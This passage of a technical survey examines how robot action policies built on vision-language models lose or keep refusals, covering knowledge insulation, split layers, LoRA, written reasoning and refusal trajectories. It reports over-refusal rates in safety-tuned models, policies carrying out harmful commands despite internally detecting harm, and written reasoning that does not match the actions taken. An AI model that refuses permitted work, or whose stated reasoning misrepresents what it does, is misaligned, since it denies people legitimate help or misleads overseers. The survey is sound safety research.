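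| Version of OpenVLA | Familiar visuals | Changed visuals |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 35.0 | 52.4 |
| One encoder frozen | 55.6 | not reported |
| Image-and-text data added | 51.1 | not reported |
| Actions as digits, and image-and-text data | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| All three changes | 78.5 | 76.6 |

Freezing one encoder on its own helped about as much as adding data. Once the other two changes were in place, freezing added almost nothing with familiar visuals and 3.5 points with changed ones. With reworded instructions, it raised success at picking up a can from 62.5% to 84.5% but lowered success on another task from 82.1% to 78.2%. The unmodified policy unexpectedly did better with changed visuals than with familiar ones, so comparisons between the two visual conditions are unreliable.

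This method does little to preserve refusals. It may help a model keep recognising a bottle of bleach, but robot training can still change every layer of the language model, including the middle layers that Lee and colleagues linked to part of the loss in safety.

### Blocking the action expert's gradients

Driess and colleagues wanted the backbone to learn from robot data without the disruption that a new action expert can cause. The expert starts with random weights, so the gradients from its early errors are a poor guide to how the backbone should change. In an ordinary policy like π0, those gradients still flow back into the backbone. Their method, knowledge insulation, stops the expert's gradients from reaching it.

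The action expert and the backbone interact only through attention, the part of each layer that passes information between tokens. Every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a weight, and the first token then receives the second token's value in proportion to that weight. Let $b$ mark the backbone's tokens (the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions) and $a$ the action expert's tokens. Leaving out the usual scaling factor and the masking among the backbone's own tokens, the attention weights are

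$$\begin{pmatrix}P_{bb}&0\\P_{ab}&P_{aa}\end{pmatrix}=\text{softmax}\begin{pmatrix}Q_bK_b^{\top}&-\infty\\Q_a\,\text{sg}(K_b)^{\top}&Q_aK_a^{\top}\end{pmatrix}$$

The softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The entry $-\infty$ becomes a weight of zero, so the backbone receives nothing from the expert. The lower row lets the expert draw on the backbone through $P_{ab}$ and on its own tokens through $P_{aa}$. The layer then combines the values:

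$$E_b=P_{bb}V_b,\qquad E_a=P_{ab}\,\text{sg}(V_b)+P_{aa}V_a$$

The stop-gradient operator, $\text{sg}$, has no effect when the policy runs, since $\text{sg}(x)=x$. In training, the software treats its output as a constant, so its derivative is zero. If the expert gives a weight of 0.3 to a backbone value of 2, the contribution is 0.6 with or without the operator. But the operator changes the derivative of that contribution with respect to the backbone value from 0.3 to 0, so training does not adjust the backbone through this contribution.

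Gradients from the expert's loss can reach the backbone only through the keys and values. The stop-gradient operator blocks both paths in every layer, so $\nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}=0$. The two losses therefore update separate weights, so Driess and colleagues can set $\alpha$ to 1 without tuning it.

The backbone still has to learn about movement, or it would have the same problem as a frozen one. Driess and colleagues therefore train it to predict action tokens made by FAST, a method that compresses a chunk of movement into a short sequence of tokens. The robot doesn't use these tokens when it runs, because the action expert produces its movements faster. The attention mask also hides the tokens from the expert, which could otherwise copy the correct movement from them during training.

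Insulation doesn't shield the backbone from robot data, because the action-token loss still reaches all of the backbone's weights and every demonstration still pairs an instruction with carrying it out. The gradient that insulation blocks may also have only a small effect. In Wall-OSS-0.5, which doesn't block the flow-matching gradient, flow matching accounted for only about 5% of the change in the backbone after the early part of training. If other policies are similar, insulation matters most at the beginning, while the expert's weights are still close to random, and the action-token loss causes most of the overwriting later.

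### What the insulation experiments found

Driess and colleagues compared the full method with versions that lacked the stop-gradient, the image-and-text data, or both. They report most results in graphs and ran ten episodes per task for each policy, so the direction of each difference is more useful than its exact size.

On the drawer task, in a kitchen absent from the training data, both π0 and the version without the stop-gradient had trouble following instructions. In a table-clearing test of policies trained on data from many robots, leaving out the image-and-text data made task completion slightly worse for the version with the stop-gradient. Leaving it out affected instruction following most in the version without the stop-gradient. With the data included, that version followed instructions well but completed less of the task than the version with the stop-gradient. For instruction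 following, the stop-gradient and the image-and-text data could therefore each partly make up for the absence of the other.

This was less true for new objects. When a mobile robot had to put items it had never handled into an open drawer, image-and-text data was particularly important for choosing the right item. Insulation can reduce the loss of what PaliGemma had learned about objects, but only the added data keeps training the model on that knowledge and can extend it.

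The method increases the computing needed for training by about 20%, because the model learns two forms of action at once. Needing fewer training steps more than offsets this. Driess and colleagues found that π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance at clearing the table. The faster training comes mainly from the action tokens, since π0-FAST, which learns only tokens, trained about as quickly. On DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks, the insulated policy scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each ±0.09, so the differences could be due to chance.

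In a separate test, *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 further on 1,718 hours of two-armed manipulation, with and without insulation. It also varied whether the model learned to write down its next subtask, such as picking up a plate. Each version made 150 attempts across six tasks. The table gives manipulation success in percent.

| | With insulation | Without insulation |
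|---|---|---|
| Trained to write subtasks | 28.0 | 24.7 |
| Not trained to write subtasks | 26.0 | 17.3 |

Insulation added 3.3 points when the model also trained on text and 8.7 when it didn't. Driess and colleagues found a similar pattern, but the scores being compared here each have a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The standard error of a difference is therefore about 5, so even the larger gain is less than two standard errors. The pattern reversed on the two tasks least like the training data, where the version with both insulation and text training succeeded in 24% of attempts and the other three in 8% to 12%, though each had only 50 attempts.

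Choghari and colleagues also started from a released policy whose action expert was already trained. Random early gradients were therefore less likely to do damage, and insulation should probably help less than it would with a new expert. They conclude from task success that both insulation and subtask training are necessary to maintain general knowledge from pretraining. Testing question answering before and after training would have measured that knowledge more directly. If the backbone refused harmful requests to begin with, testing it on a set of them before and after would have shown more directly whether it still did.

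### Toyota's evidence against action tokens

Insulation depends on action tokens. In a study at the Toyota Research Institute, however, Lin and colleagues found that co-training on FAST action tokens brought no statistically significant improvement in any setting and reduced success on simulated tasks absent from the training data.

Lin and colleagues then checked whether the tokens would help when combined with image-and-text data, as Driess and colleagues' results suggest. They trained three policies that differed only in the first phase. One used image-and-text data alone, another added FAST tokens from their own 523 hours of demonstrations, and a third also added tokens from 1,150 hours recorded on other robots. All three then learned continuous movements while training on image-and-text data. The policy without action tokens generalised best to unseen tasks. The extra robot hours made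 the tokens significantly less harmful, so Lin and colleagues say that tokens might help with much more data.

They attribute this to FAST tokens preserving almost every detail of a movement. Learning to predict these tokens may push the backbone towards exact motions and away from features that carry over to new tasks.

This doesn't refute knowledge insulation, because the tokens serve a different purpose in the two systems. In an insulated policy, they replace the gradient from the action expert, and without them the backbone would learn nothing from robot data. Toyota's policies apparently had no stop-gradient, so the backbone learned from both the tokens and that gradient. The connection to the action network also differs. Toyota's backbone passes information only through one special token's activations in the last four layers, while the expert in an insulated policy uses keys and values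 from every layer. A fair test would add a stop-gradient to Toyota's set-up and repeat the comparison.

The result counts against the idea that training a backbone on action tokens does it little harm. If action tokens make the backbone worse at generalising to unfamiliar instructions, they could also weaken its refusals, and a stop-gradient on the action expert would not prevent this.

### Separate layers for conversation and control

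Zhou and colleagues divide the backbone itself. After attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. ChatVLA has two of these networks in each layer, one for conversation and one for robot control, and shares the attention between them:

$$x'=x+\text{Attention}(x),\qquad x_{\text{next}}=x'+\begin{cases}\text{FFN}_{\text{talk}}(x') & \text{for a question}\\ \text{FFN}_{\text{robot}}(x') & \text{for a robot command}\end{cases}$$

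The system prompt "Answer based on question" selects the conversation networks, and "Predict robot action" selects the control networks. Only one set runs at a time, so the model is no slower than its backbone, Qwen2-VL with 2 billion weights. The first phase of training uses robot data and activates only the control networks, so the demonstrations can't overwrite the conversation networks. But the demonstrations do change the shared attention, so the conversation networks later receive different inputs from the ones they learned on.

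ChatVLA answers questions nearly as well as its backbone, Qwen2-VL. It scored 69.0 on MMBench and 83.3 on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, while Qwen2-VL scored 74.9 and 88.6. On twelve short tasks in a bathroom, in a kitchen and on a table, ChatVLA succeeded in 55 of 107 trials, compared with 20 for OpenVLA and 18 for Octo, two other robot policies. ChatVLA also did much better than both on four multi-step tasks, such as sorting toys and putting a toy in a drawer.

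It is hard to say how much of this comes from the separate layers, because ChatVLA also differs from the other policies in its backbone, its written reasoning and its two-phase training. The main experiments also don't include a version with a single shared feed-forward network. The separate layers may be essential, or most of the effect may come from the image-and-text data in the second training phase.

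ChatVLA's routing protects refusals from robot training, but it can also keep them from affecting the robot's movements, which question-answering scores don't measure. Suppose a developer adds refusal conversations to the second phase of training. These conversations train the conversation networks and the shared attention. When someone tells the robot to pour bleach into a kettle, the command arrives with the control prompt, so the conversation networks don't run and nothing they learned about refusing affects the movement. Changes in the shared attention could still affect it, but only through control networks trained entirely on carrying out instructions.

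InstructVLA, another policy from 2025, separates its experts less strictly. They are small LoRA modules inside one language model, and a learned gate sets how much each contributes. Weights involved in refusing could therefore contribute when the robot receives a command, which ChatVLA's fixed routing rules out. An experiment with harmful commands could test whether they do.

### Small updates and movements written as language

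Hancock and colleagues argue that robot training causes forgetting because action data looks nothing like the text a VLM learned from. Their policy, VLM2VLA, therefore writes movements in ordinary text. It first lists subtasks, then describes a motion such as "move down and slightly forward", and finally writes a list of numbers for how far to move in each direction and whether to close the gripper. Before any robot training, the backbone gave such text a much higher probability than the rare tokens that many policies use for actions.

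Because the new data is close to the old, they can train with LoRA alone, which adds a small correction to each fixed weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling constant unrelated to the loss weight above. Hancock and colleagues use $\alpha=32$ and rank $r=16$. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, $B$ and $A$ together have 128,000 weights, or 0.8% of the original 16 million.

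They also trained an otherwise identical version that replaces each digit with one of the backbone's ten least likely tokens. The table compares scores on five tests of image understanding and includes π0.5, whose developers relied on co-training.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B (backbone) | VLM2VLA | VLM2VLA with action tokens | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 | 24.0 |
| TextVQA | 68.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 | 10.0 |
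| DocVQA | 80.6 | 78.4 | 74.6 | 4.6 |
| ChartQA | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 | 5.1 |
| RealWorldQA | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 2.7 |

Both versions kept most of their scores, so LoRA probably prevented most of the forgetting and the wording of the actions contributed less. π0.5 did very badly despite training on web data. Part of the gap comes from its smaller backbone and from the test set-up, which masked all but one of its camera inputs. Even so, co-training evidently doesn't guarantee that a policy can still answer questions.

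On the robot, OpenVLA did best at the two simplest tasks, which resemble the training data, and VLM2VLA was competitive. VLM2VLA did clearly better when the instruction was in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi. But it was slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds for each cycle of planning and movement. The robot could move its gripper in three directions but not rotate it.

This is a promising backbone for refusals, because Gemma 3 12B is an instruction-tuned chat model and LoRA leaves all its original weights unchanged. But small updates don't guarantee that refusals will survive. LoRA at rank 8, half the rank used here, made Gulati and Raval's smaller Gemma 3 give badly misaligned answers to questions about photographs. Their training data was harmful, though, unlike robot demonstrations.

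VLM2VLA is also unusual in that refusals and movements come from the same vocabulary, so the model could in principle answer a harmful command with "I won't do that" instead of the list of numbers. However, the software prompts the model for only the list and retries when the output has the wrong format, which happened in about 10% of cycles. It would presumably treat a refusal as a formatting error and retry until the model produced a movement. A developer using this design would need to make the software recognise a refusal and stop.

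### Whether a preserved refusal reaches the arm

All of these methods aim to keep the backbone intact, but an action expert works from the backbone's internal features and never receives a written refusal. The features might still carry a signal that the request is harmful. A simplified expert shows why that may not help. Let its output depend on a vector $t$ that encodes the task and a number $h$ that is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones:

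$$v=W_t\,t+W_h\,h$$

The flow-matching gradient for $W_h$ is $2\,(v-(A-\epsilon))\,h$. In a dataset of harmless demonstrations, $h$ is always 0, so the gradient is always 0 and $W_h$ keeps its random starting values. Even if the backbone preserves the harm signal perfectly, a harmful request only shifts the movement by $W_h$, which is arbitrary. To hold the arm still, that shift would have to cancel the whole movement, and no training example pushes $W_h$ toward doing that.

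With a real expert, $h$ would vary a little across harmless demonstrations, because some involve knives and stoves. A backbone that is about to refuse might also encode the task less clearly, which could make the robot fail by accident. But such failures are a poor safety mechanism, and the expert would get better at avoiding them as its training covered more varied instructions.

The robot results partly support this argument. Karne and Balaji's probe could still detect bluntly harmful requests from π0.5's activations, but the policy carried them out anyway. Hancock and colleagues found a similar gap with harmless knowledge. They asked the robot to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who doesn't appear in the robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the version with action tokens in 30%, although the two had similar scores on most image tests.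 Hancock and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge is disconnected from the tokens it uses to act. Some of the gap may have arisen earlier, in the written plans, since the token version also had more trouble with instructions in other languages.

However, image-and-text data helped Driess and colleagues' robot choose objects it had never handled, so knowledge from outside the robot data can reach the action expert. Preserved knowledge about what things are should still transfer to movement much more readily than a preserved tendency to refuse. Every demonstration trains the expert to use features that identify the named object. A new object changes the values of those features, and the expert responds with a movement it was trained on. To refuse, it would have to produce a response it was never trained on, based on features that never mattered in training.

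### When blocking and mixing work together

Refusal conversations should come before the backbone is completely frozen, because afterward they can't change its weights and only waste compute. In an insulated policy, they are useful throughout training because the action tokens keep changing the backbone, and the refusal examples can counteract those changes. Insulation also blocks a new expert's erratic gradients from reaching the backbone, so the refusal examples don't have to counteract those too. Insulation and refusal examples should complement each other most when the expert starts from random weights and the backbone has refusals worth keeping.

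In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a policy that meets both conditions. It performs simulated laboratory work, such as pouring reagents and pressing a heater button, and its backbone is the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B refuses some requests for physical harm, so the 4B model probably does too, and robot training could weaken those refusals. They would clearly be useful in a laboratory robot. In training, the backbone first learns FAST action tokens, and then a new action expert learns continuous movements under knowledge insulation.

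The stop-gradient insulates the backbone only in the second stage, when the action expert is added. In the first stage, training on action tokens can change any refusal behavior the backbone had. A developer who wanted to keep the refusals would need to mix safety data into the first stage. Counting refusals after each stage would show whether the stop-gradient preserved them or they had already been lost.

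Blocking gradients can also keep safety demonstrations from training the backbone. Suppose a developer adds demonstrations in which the robot holds still after a harmful command. In an ordinary policy, the expert's loss on those examples would train the backbone to make harmful and harmless commands easier to tell apart. Under insulation, that gradient stops at the expert, which can use only the distinction the backbone already makes. The developer would have to include the same examples as action tokens for the backbone to learn the distinction.

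## Training the policy to reason in words before it moves

Refusal conversations and robot demonstrations are usually separate training examples, so a policy can learn from both without learning any connection between them. Embodied chain-of-thought puts words and movement into the same example. The policy first generates a short text about the scene, its plan and its next movement, then produces the action with that text in its context. If the text included a judgement about danger, that judgement could affect the action.

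### How the reasoning gets into the demonstrations

Robot recordings come without any reasoning, and people can't write it by hand for millions of moments. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, generated it automatically for BridgeData V2, a set of 60,000 demonstrations on a small robot arm. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. A VLM (Prismatic-7B) describes the scene.
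2. An object detector draws a box around each object mentioned in the instruction or the description.
3. A script works out how the robot moves over the next four time steps and picks one of 729 stock phrases, such as "move left".
4. Two other vision models help locate the gripper in the image.
5. The language model Gemini 1.0 receives the instruction, the description and the movement phrases, and writes a plan, the current subtask and a brief reason for each choice.

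Processing 2.5 million moments took seven days. The finished text restates the task, then gives the plan, the current subtask, the next movement, the gripper's position in pixels and the boxes around the objects. A typical line about movement reads "The sponge is below the robot, so move down". Gemini supplied these plausible reasons after a person had already made the movements.

The action tokens come straight after the text. If $r$ is the reasoning, the policy splits into two factors:

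$$\pi_\theta(A,r\mid o)=\pi_\theta(r\mid o)\;\pi_\theta(A\mid o,r)$$

The ordinary next-token loss trains the model to predict both the reasoning text $r$ and the action $A$. On the robot, the model first writes $r$, then predicts $A$ from the observation and the text it wrote. The action can depend on that text but doesn't have to.

### The 2024 gain and what it left out

Zawalski and colleagues compared this policy with a version of OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations without reasoning. Each policy made 314 attempts on a real robot. Reasoning raised manipulation success from 44% to 66% with a familiar camera position, and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one. A policy that wrote only about plans and subtasks succeeded in 48% of attempts with both camera positions, so much of the gain came from the text about boxes, gripper position and movement.

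Although the policy wrote text at every step, it lost its backbone's ability to answer questions in chat, as OpenVLA did. When Zawalski and colleagues trained another version on a 3:1 mix of robot data and Prismatic's own image-and-text data, it could chat again. In ChatVLA's experiments, including reasoning in the demonstrations did restore a little question answering.

The version trained on Prismatic's data deserves more attention than it has had. That data includes the ShareGPT conversations, some of which contain refusals. If the whole dataset was used, the robot policy was trained partly on refusal conversations. The evaluation measured manipulation success and included an informal check of the chat, but did not count refusals.

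### Cheaper ways to train on reasoning

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, asked why reasoning helps. It might improve the model's internal features, make the actions easier to learn, or simply give the model more computation before it acts. They tested these explanations with training recipes that don't require the robot to write anything while it works:

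- Pre-training teaches the model to write reasoning first and to act afterwards.
- Co-training fills half of each batch with reasoning examples and half with action examples.
- Dropout trains on reasoning followed by action, but leaves the reasoning out of some examples.
- Scaffolding shows the model the reasoning as input without training it to write any, and also leaves it out of some examples.
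- Thinking tokens are meaningless filler that adds computation.

The table gives manipulation success in percent. The simulated results come from 13,500 episodes per policy, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. The standard errors on the real robot are 4 to 5 points.

| Recipe | Simulation (LIBERO-90) | Real robot (Bridge) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning data | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Full reasoning, written before each action | 76.6 | 77.5 |
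| Dropout | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Pre-training | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Scaffolding | 70.3 | not tested |
| Co-training | 69.3 | not tested |
| Thinking tokens | 63.4 to 63.9 | not tested |

Extra computation alone made the policy worse, so the content of the text matters. In simulation, the dropout policy did as well as full reasoning without generating any text. On the real robot, which faced more varied tasks, the dropout policy did worse than full reasoning, mainly because it picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle.

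Co-training on the reasoning as separate examples added only 1.9 points, even though the reasoning described the scenes in which the robot had to act. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the model learned to reason and to act with largely separate weights. Refusal conversations have even less in common with the demonstrations, so they may affect the robot's movements even less.

### Toyota's comparison

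Lin and colleagues asked whether a policy benefits from writing its reasoning or only from having trained on it. They used three kinds of intermediate content: movement phrases from a script, descriptions by GPT-5, and discrete codes for the motion in videos. For each, they trained three policies:

- One learned to act from the reasoning in half of its examples, then acted without it on the robot.
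- Another had the same training but wrote the reasoning before every action.
- The last always acted from the reasoning, in its final phase of training and on the robot.

In simulation, policies that reasoned before acting sometimes beat policies trained on robot data alone, but they never beat policies that had learned the same content through ordinary two-phase co-training. Reasoning lowered success when it used GPT-5's descriptions or the video codes.

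Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. Their simulated tasks were direct, with a clear goal and immediate visual feedback, so they required little reasoning in words. The reasoning also contained mistakes, and a policy that acts on a mistaken description makes a worse movement. They add that their texts mostly described small motions and contained no high-level plans.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Toyota's best co-training recipe for annotations of robot recordings used the text only in the first phase, which is close to what Chen, Belkhale and colleagues call pre-training. Their pre-trained policy scored 8 points below full reasoning on the real robot, but the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. In both studies, most of the benefit may come from learning the text early, whether or not the policy ever generates it.

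A policy can keep the better features it gained from reasoning after it stops writing out its reasoning, but it has to make a safety judgement about a new command when the command arrives.

### Putting a safety judgement in the text

A developer could add two fields to the reasoning, one for the hazard and one for the decision. In the invented example below, the first column of text shows a harmful command and the second shows a harmless one about the same bottle. The model receives the image and the instruction and learns to produce everything below them.

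| Part | Harmful command | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A counter with a kettle and a bottle of bleach | The same counter |
| Instruction | "Pour the bleach into the kettle." | "Put the bleach in the cupboard." |
| Hazard | Bleach is poisonous, and people drink from the kettle. | None, because the bottle is closed. |
| Decision | Stop. | Act. |
| Plan and next movement | Left out | Grasp the bottle and carry it to the cupboard. Move left. |
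| Action | No movement, gripper unchanged | The recorded movement |

The order matters because the model writes from left to right. Naming the hazard first lets the decision depend on it. Putting the decision before the plan keeps the model from writing several lines about how to pour bleach before it decides whether to pour it. This also saves time, because the policy doesn't write a plan when it decides to stop.

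Gemini or a newer model could fill in these fields for existing demonstrations, but almost every entry would be "none" and "act", and this would teach the policy to ignore them. Let $d$ be the decision. The most that $d$ can lower the loss on the action is

$$I(A;d\mid o)=H(A\mid o)-H(A\mid o,d),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the action. If $d$ is always "act", this quantity is zero. The policy then has no more reason to use the word than an action expert has to use a harm signal that never varies, and the arm might carry on even if someone changed the word to "stop".

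When the training data also includes harmful commands that end in no movement, the policy's written decision to "act" or "stop" helps predict the action. The policy could still learn to recognise those commands directly and ignore what it wrote. A stricter approach would include some harmless demonstrations twice, once with "act" and the recorded movement and once with "stop" and no movement. The image and instruction would be identical, so only the word could determine the right action. With equal numbers of each, a policy that used the word would have an average loss $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) lower than one that ignored it. In these examples, the developer would have to supply the word as input rather than train the model to write it, because otherwise the model would learn to stop at random. None of the robot studies discussed here tried this.

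The robot's software could also enforce the decision by sending no action to the motors unless the decision field contained "act". The decision would then determine whether the arm moved, even if the action tokens did not depend on it. The remaining risk is that the model writes "act" when it should write "stop".

### What reasoning did for refusals in VLMs

In *SAFECOT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving a reason improves refusals in VLMs that output only text. They fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of safety data and general image questions. One version learned to refuse with a stock phrase. Another learned to write a fixed sentence naming the kind of risk, such as violence, before refusing. A third was trained on explanations that Llama 3.2 Vision had generated from the image, the request and the risk category.

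The test used 300 neutral requests, each paired with one picture that made it safe and one that made it unsafe. This suits a household robot, since the safety of "pour that into the kettle" also depends on the picture. The table gives the percentage of unsafe pairs refused and safe pairs answered, as judged by a language model.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B: unsafe refused | Qwen2-VL-7B: safe answered | Llama 3.2 11B: unsafe refused | Llama 3.2 11B: safe answered |
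|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 98.2 | 12.3 | 98.7 |
| Refusal only | 98.6 | 7.8 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| Fixed reason, then refusal | 79.4 | 40.4 | 51.7 | 67.0 |
| Generated reason, then refusal | 46.8 | 78.6 | 66.3 | 74.5 |

Models that learned only to refuse rejected almost everything in this test, even though half of their training data was ordinary questions with helpful answers. The Llama version still answered 98% of ordinary image questions. This fits the evidence that general data can't replace harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. Adding reasons greatly reduced over-refusal but also let more unsafe requests through. A model that misses a third to a half of unsafe cases is a weak safeguard for a robot that can injure someone.

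The fixed sentences didn't depend on the picture, so the improvement can't come from better scene descriptions in the training data. Perhaps having to name a category made the models less likely to refuse requests that fit none. The amount of safety data also mattered. With 100 unsafe examples instead of 2,030, the Llama model with fixed reasons answered 91.2% of the safe pairs and refused 46.2% of the unsafe ones.

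The refusal rates depend heavily on how refusals are counted. For Llama with generated reasons, Ma and colleagues found a rate of 66.3% when a language model judged the responses, but 35.0% when they searched for stock refusal phrases. The effect on over-refusal went in the same direction under both methods.

### Robot policies that think before acting

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes an action model that generates written reasoning between movements. While a humanoid packed a white bag, the model generated notes such as "next step: pick up the yellow tennis ball", followed by descriptions of how the arms and wrists should move. When a bottle slipped out of the right hand and landed near the left, the next note was to pick it up with the left hand. The model made more progress on multi-step tasks with thinking turned on.

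The developers list "thinking about safety before acting" among their safety measures, but the safety results they report are for the separate embodied reasoning model. They don't report how often the action model wrote that a command was dangerous, or whether it then stopped. The notes from the bag-packing run describe steps and motions and contain no judgement of danger.

The action model may also be poorly suited to difficult judgements. On eight long tasks, it scored at most 44% for progress when it planned for itself, while the system often scored near 80% when the embodied reasoning model did the planning. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* attributes the gap to the action model being smaller and trained mainly to produce movements. A small policy could still learn to recognise bleach and a kettle, but it would probably miss hazards that take more knowledge to recognise.

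Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy with 10 billion parameters, comes closer to making a written safety judgement. Before it plans a path, it writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre, such as stopping for a stop sign. It judges the road, not whether a passenger's request is harmful. Researchers have tested whether changing its text changes what the car does.

### Editing the reasoning and watching the robot

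*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance on the task, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. It notes that developers have mostly trained for functional reasoning. A policy may write "grasp the cup" and then grasp the cup because it used the picture to work out the words and the action separately, so only an intervention can show whether the words affected the action.

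In the earliest such test, Zawalski and colleagues let a person interrupt the robot once per attempt with a comment such as "release the mushroom now!". ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning to match, and the policy used the new text for five steps. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 32% to 80%. OpenVLA and RT-2-X, which received the correction as part of their instructions, gained less.

Two studies from 2026 tested another policy, DeepThinkVLA, and reached opposite conclusions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* gave the policy instructions naming the wrong object, but replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it had written for the correct instructions. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instructions. The test used LIBERO-Goal, where the scene alone doesn't reveal the task, so the robot has to rely on language.

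In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning but not the instruction. They ran the same 100 simulated episodes with each kind of reasoning text.

| Reasoning given to DeepThinkVLA | Manipulation success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Wrong about whether it holds the object | 87% |
| Wrong object | 87% |
| Wrong positions | 88% |
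| Opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. Gripper commands differed from the original run in 19% to 27% of the edited steps, but gibberish changed them about as often as meaningful edits did.

They also compared what the policy wrote about its gripper with what the gripper did. When the policy wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved that way 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and otherwise barely moved. The 9.0% probably makes the mismatch look worse than it is, because fingers that are already closed don't need to move for a grasp, and "pick up the pot" may describe an action several steps away. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. When the policy wrote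 that it would release an object, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

Whether the instruction is correct probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. DeepThinkVLA can get the target from a correct instruction without the reasoning, but when the instruction is wrong, only the reasoning contains the right target, and the policy uses it. Karnik and colleagues also say the earlier study found that the policy responds to object names but not to spatial words or the order of steps.

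The experiments suggest that this policy follows object names much more readily than words like "release", so a written "stop" may not override a harmful instruction. The instruction would still be in the context, naming the bleach and the kettle, and the safety judgement would contradict it with only a single word about what to do. This is an inference, because the experiments did not include harmful commands or a decision to stop, but it is a good reason not to rely on the text alone.

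Alpamayo responded better to edited reasoning. In one scene, it wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this with reasoning that called for a stop, the planned path slowed the car towards one. They then trained a separate model to spot faulty reasoning and steer the policy towards better text as it wrote. On 300 difficult clips, this reduced the share with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 clips, the share fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. The same method raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about its grip from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate stayed at about 78%.

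Written reasoning can control a policy's movements, but training the policy to write reasoning doesn't ensure that its movements will follow it. This may be easier to achieve in driving, where stopping is routine. Driving data contains many examples of the word "stop" followed by braking, while standard manipulation data has no equivalent.

In *RoboAlign*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that extra training in reasoning about robot scenes often failed to improve control. RoboBrain 2.0 had the best reasoning scores of the models they compared but produced the least successful robot policy. They therefore reward reasoning for the action it leads to. The model writes its reasoning and then a sequence of action tokens. Half of its reward is for using the right format, and the other half is proportional to the fraction of the demonstrated sequence it reproduces before its first mistake.

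The reward training raised manipulation success by 17.5% on LIBERO and by 106.6% on a real robot, relative to the same model before that training. These gains don't show that the words steered the arm, because Kim and colleagues attached a new action network to the frozen model before testing it. To teach safety, the training would also need to include harmful commands whose correct action is to stop.

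### The delay before each movement

OpenVLA generates 7 tokens per step, while the policy of Zawalski and colleagues generates about 350. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues found that, on a consumer graphics card, a policy without reasoning chose 3 to 4 actions per second, while the same design with reasoning chose 0.3 to 0.5. Optimised software on a much more expensive processor raised the reasoning policy's rate to 1 to 1.2 actions per second. Their headline figure of a threefold speed-up from leaving out the reasoning compares the policy without reasoning on the consumer card with the reasoning policy on the expensive processor. When both run on the consumer card, the difference is closer to tenfold.

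Zawalski and colleagues made the policy 24% faster by reusing the same higher-level reasoning for five steps at a time. Running two copies of the policy, one to update the reasoning and one to act, made it 40% faster but doubled the computation. Neither change reduced success in their 25 trials.

A safety judgement alone would be much shorter. If it took 25 tokens, it would add 7% to a 350-token text but more than quadruple the output of a policy that writes only 7 action tokens. How often the policy needs to write it depends on the hazard. Bleach in a kettle is dangerous from the moment the command arrives, so one judgement before the first movement would be enough. A child's hand can appear near a hot pan at any time, and a judgement updated only every five steps would miss it until the next update.

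Kadam and Parsa describe VLingNav, a navigation policy that reasons only when it needs to. This is a sensible way to save planning time, but a policy that decides when to consider safety may skip the check when it fails to detect a danger. Checking every new command would avoid this but add a short pause before the robot starts.

Correcting faulty reasoning while the policy writes it adds further delay. Karnik and colleagues' method increased Alpamayo's computing time by about 81%, to 2.3 seconds per step on a data-centre processor. With DeepThinkVLA, a step took 4.4 seconds. A car or robot arm that has to react to a person can't wait that long, so it would still need a faster way to stop.

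## Pairing harmful instructions with refusal movements

A refusal trajectory pairs a harmful instruction with a movement that doesn't carry it out. The refusal is in the movement itself, rather than in a sentence as in a refusal conversation. The policy trains on the trajectory as it would on any other demonstration.

### Why words may not stop the arm

Robot policies seem to follow words only where their training made the words necessary. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four policies whose training had always paired each scene with the same target object, so the scene alone was enough to identify the target. When asked to pick up a different object that was visible and within reach, the robot went for the old one in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials. The policies had encoded the request, since probes could accurately recover the requested object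 from their activations.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, used a simulated kitchen in which ten tasks share one layout, so only the instruction identifies the right task. When the instruction changed to another task, two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T completed the new task in 92% and 96% of episodes.

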